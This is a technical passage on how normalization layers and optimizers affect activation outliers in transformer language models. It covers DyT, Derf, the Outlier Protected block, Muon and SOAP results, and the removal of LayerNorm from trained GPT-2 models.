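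The table gives results for 125-million-parameter OPT models, with kurtosis averaged over layers. The models in the last four rows were trained without dropout (random zeroing of values during training) and with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0004.

| Optimizer and settings | Block | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, standard settings | Pre-norm | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
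| AdamW, standard settings | Outlier Protected | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| AdamW, higher learning rate | Pre-norm | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| AdamW, higher learning rate | Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| SOAP, higher learning rate | Pre-norm | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| SOAP, higher learning rate | Outlier Protected | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The lowest value, 1.2, is close to the minimum of 1. A single coordinate 3.7 times as large as each of the others would produce it. Changing either the block or the optimizer helped, and changing both helped most.

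The Outlier Protected block reads the stream without a bounded function, so small outliers do not depend on the flattening that DyT introduces. But we can't credit the whole reduction to the missing norms, because the block also uses smaller block outputs and query-key normalization. In He and colleagues' 130-million-parameter models, those two changes lowered peak kurtosis about tenfold with the ordinary norms still in place. Removing the norms may therefore have added less than the comparison with a standard pre-norm model suggests.

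The heavy tails also remain at the input to the final prediction matrix, where kurtosis was similar in the Outlier Protected and pre-norm models. He and colleagues conclude that outliers arise partly from the task itself, because the network has to arrange its vectors to suit next-token prediction. They add that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the last layers of either design, perhaps because such outliers would make different tokens' vectors too similar for a linear prediction to separate.

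### Massive activations under DyT

DyT also suppresses massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury et al., 2025) tested it in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 billion tokens. DyT alone lowered scores on downstream tasks, but combining it with a method that controls the size of the weights preserved performance and still suppressed the massive activations.

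This method is Target Variance Rescaling, which Owen, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training*, introduced for models with ordinary norms. During training, it repeatedly resets the spread of each weight matrix to a chosen value:

$$W\leftarrow \sigma_{\text{target}}\,\frac{W-\mu_W}{\sigma_W}+\mu_W .$$

Here $\mu_W$ and $\sigma_W$ are the mean and standard deviation of the matrix's entries. The method also reduces extreme activations in RMSNorm models, so the combined result is weaker evidence about DyT than the result for DyT alone.

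Owen and colleagues also found that trained models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, setting these values to zero where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977. Replacing them with their averages left perplexity at 5.13, so the model needs the values but not their variation. In Falcon-2-11B, zeroing them raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28, so a model can learn to work without them.

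### Derf and other successors to DyT

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) shows how to derive DyT from RMSNorm. The same paper proposes a related function, the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, which treats outliers more like a normalization layer does. The connection is easy to see if we separate one coordinate from the rest in RMSNorm's denominator:

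$$\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}=\frac{\sqrt d\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+C}},\qquad C=\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^2 .$$

If $C$ is held constant, this becomes a bounded S-shaped function of $x_i$ alone. It maps an outlier to the same value as RMSNorm does, as long as the other coordinates keep their size. But it omits the outlier's effect on the other coordinates, which is what matters for rescaling.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for the best function by training image models with many candidates. Good ones were centred on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and either always increasing or always decreasing. Some unbounded functions also trained successfully, but only if they grew slowly. The fastest-growing one that still converged was logarithmic, while a straight line diverged. The best candidate was the error function, erf, which has a shape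 similar to tanh but flattens sooner. They call the resulting layer Derf:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x_i+s)+\beta_i ,$$

where $s$ is one learned shift per layer. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, Derf and LayerNorm both reached a validation loss of 2.94, and DyT reached 2.97. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared accuracy and loss rather than outliers, so it is unclear whether Derf suppresses them as DyT does.

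Derf works badly with Muon, the optimizer that strongly reduced outliers when combined with a single-scale norm. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* tested both bounded functions in 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained for 1,000 steps, or about a billion tokens. The table gives the average validation loss over three seeds.

| Layer | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
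| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the loss with RMSNorm and DyT but raised it with Derf. At the learning rates used, Muon's weights grew to about 2.2 times the size of AdamW's, and the activations grew with them. In layer 15 near the end of training, 83% of Derf's outputs were saturated (above 0.99 in magnitude before the gain) under Muon, compared with 10% under AdamW.

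When 83% of a layer's coordinates are saturated, most of its inputs have become too large for the function, so their differences in size disappear. This is a different problem from having a few outliers. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, erf reaches 99% of its limit at an input of about 3.6, and tanh at about 5.3. RMSNorm never has this problem because its denominator grows with the magnitude of the residual stream.

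*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* reports two remedies for Derf's loss gap to RMSNorm. Starting $\alpha$ at 0.3 instead of 0.5 closed about 80% of the gap, and a method that mostly divides the inputs by a running estimate of their standard deviation closed about 84%. The second remedy restores part of the normalization, but every token in a training step shares the same estimate, so an outlier at one token could not rescale only that token's other coordinates. The runs were short and did not measure outlier dimensions, so it is unknown whether Derf with either remedy would avoid them under Muon.

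### Removing LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models

A network trained with DyT or the Outlier Protected block develops its weights without a LayerNorm or RMSNorm on the residual stream. Removing normalization from a trained model, after the outliers and gains have formed, tests whether the model still needs the division by the standard deviation or RMS to make good predictions.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. They kept the mean subtraction, the gains and the biases, but replaced each token's standard deviation with one fixed number $\bar\sigma$:

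$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta_i .$$

The layer is then linear and can be merged into the weights that follow. Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time while fine-tuning on web text:

1. Fine-tune the model for a while with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Freeze the denominator of the first feed-forward norm at the average standard deviation over tokens, then fine-tune until the loss settles.
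3. Do the same for the feed-forward norms in the remaining layers.
4. Repeat this for the norms that feed queries and keys and for those that feed values, treating the two as separate layers.
5. Freeze the final norm before the prediction.

The first token makes LayerNorm particularly difficult to remove. In GPT-2, the vectors for the first token and the end-of-text marker consistently have larger standard deviations than those for other tokens. LayerNorm divides each vector by its own standard deviation, but a fixed denominator lets the large values reach the next block. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss for differences between tokens' standard deviations at the final norm. They calculated the target standard deviation from ordinary tokens only but applied the penalty to all tokens, so it pushes the first token's standard deviation down towards the others'.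 The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, which means that the model learned to give its vectors similar standard deviations.

This limits the first token's large activations but may not eliminate them. At GPT-2 Small's width of 768, a first token with the target standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ could still have one coordinate as far as $27.7\hat\sigma$ from the mean. The penalty also applies only to the final stream. As Owen and colleagues note, massive activations typically appear in early layers and shrink in the last ones, so a large value could persist in the middle of the network if a later block cancelled it.

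Removing LayerNorm increased the loss only slightly. The table compares the models without LayerNorm to models that had the same amount of fine-tuning with LayerNorm left in.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
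| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit and cannot play a substantial role in how these models predict text. With a fixed denominator, an outlier can't rescale the other coordinates of its token, so trained GPT-2 models can evidently do almost as well without that mechanism. This fits Qiu and colleagues' emphasis on training stability better than it fits the idea that a trained model needs outliers to predict well.

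The fixed denominator makes the largest model fragile. On the Pile, a broad text collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a tiny fraction of the text caused nearly all of the increase in the average. When Baroni and colleagues excluded passages containing tokens that never occur in the web text used for fine-tuning, such as unusual control characters, the modified model's average loss fell to 2.40.
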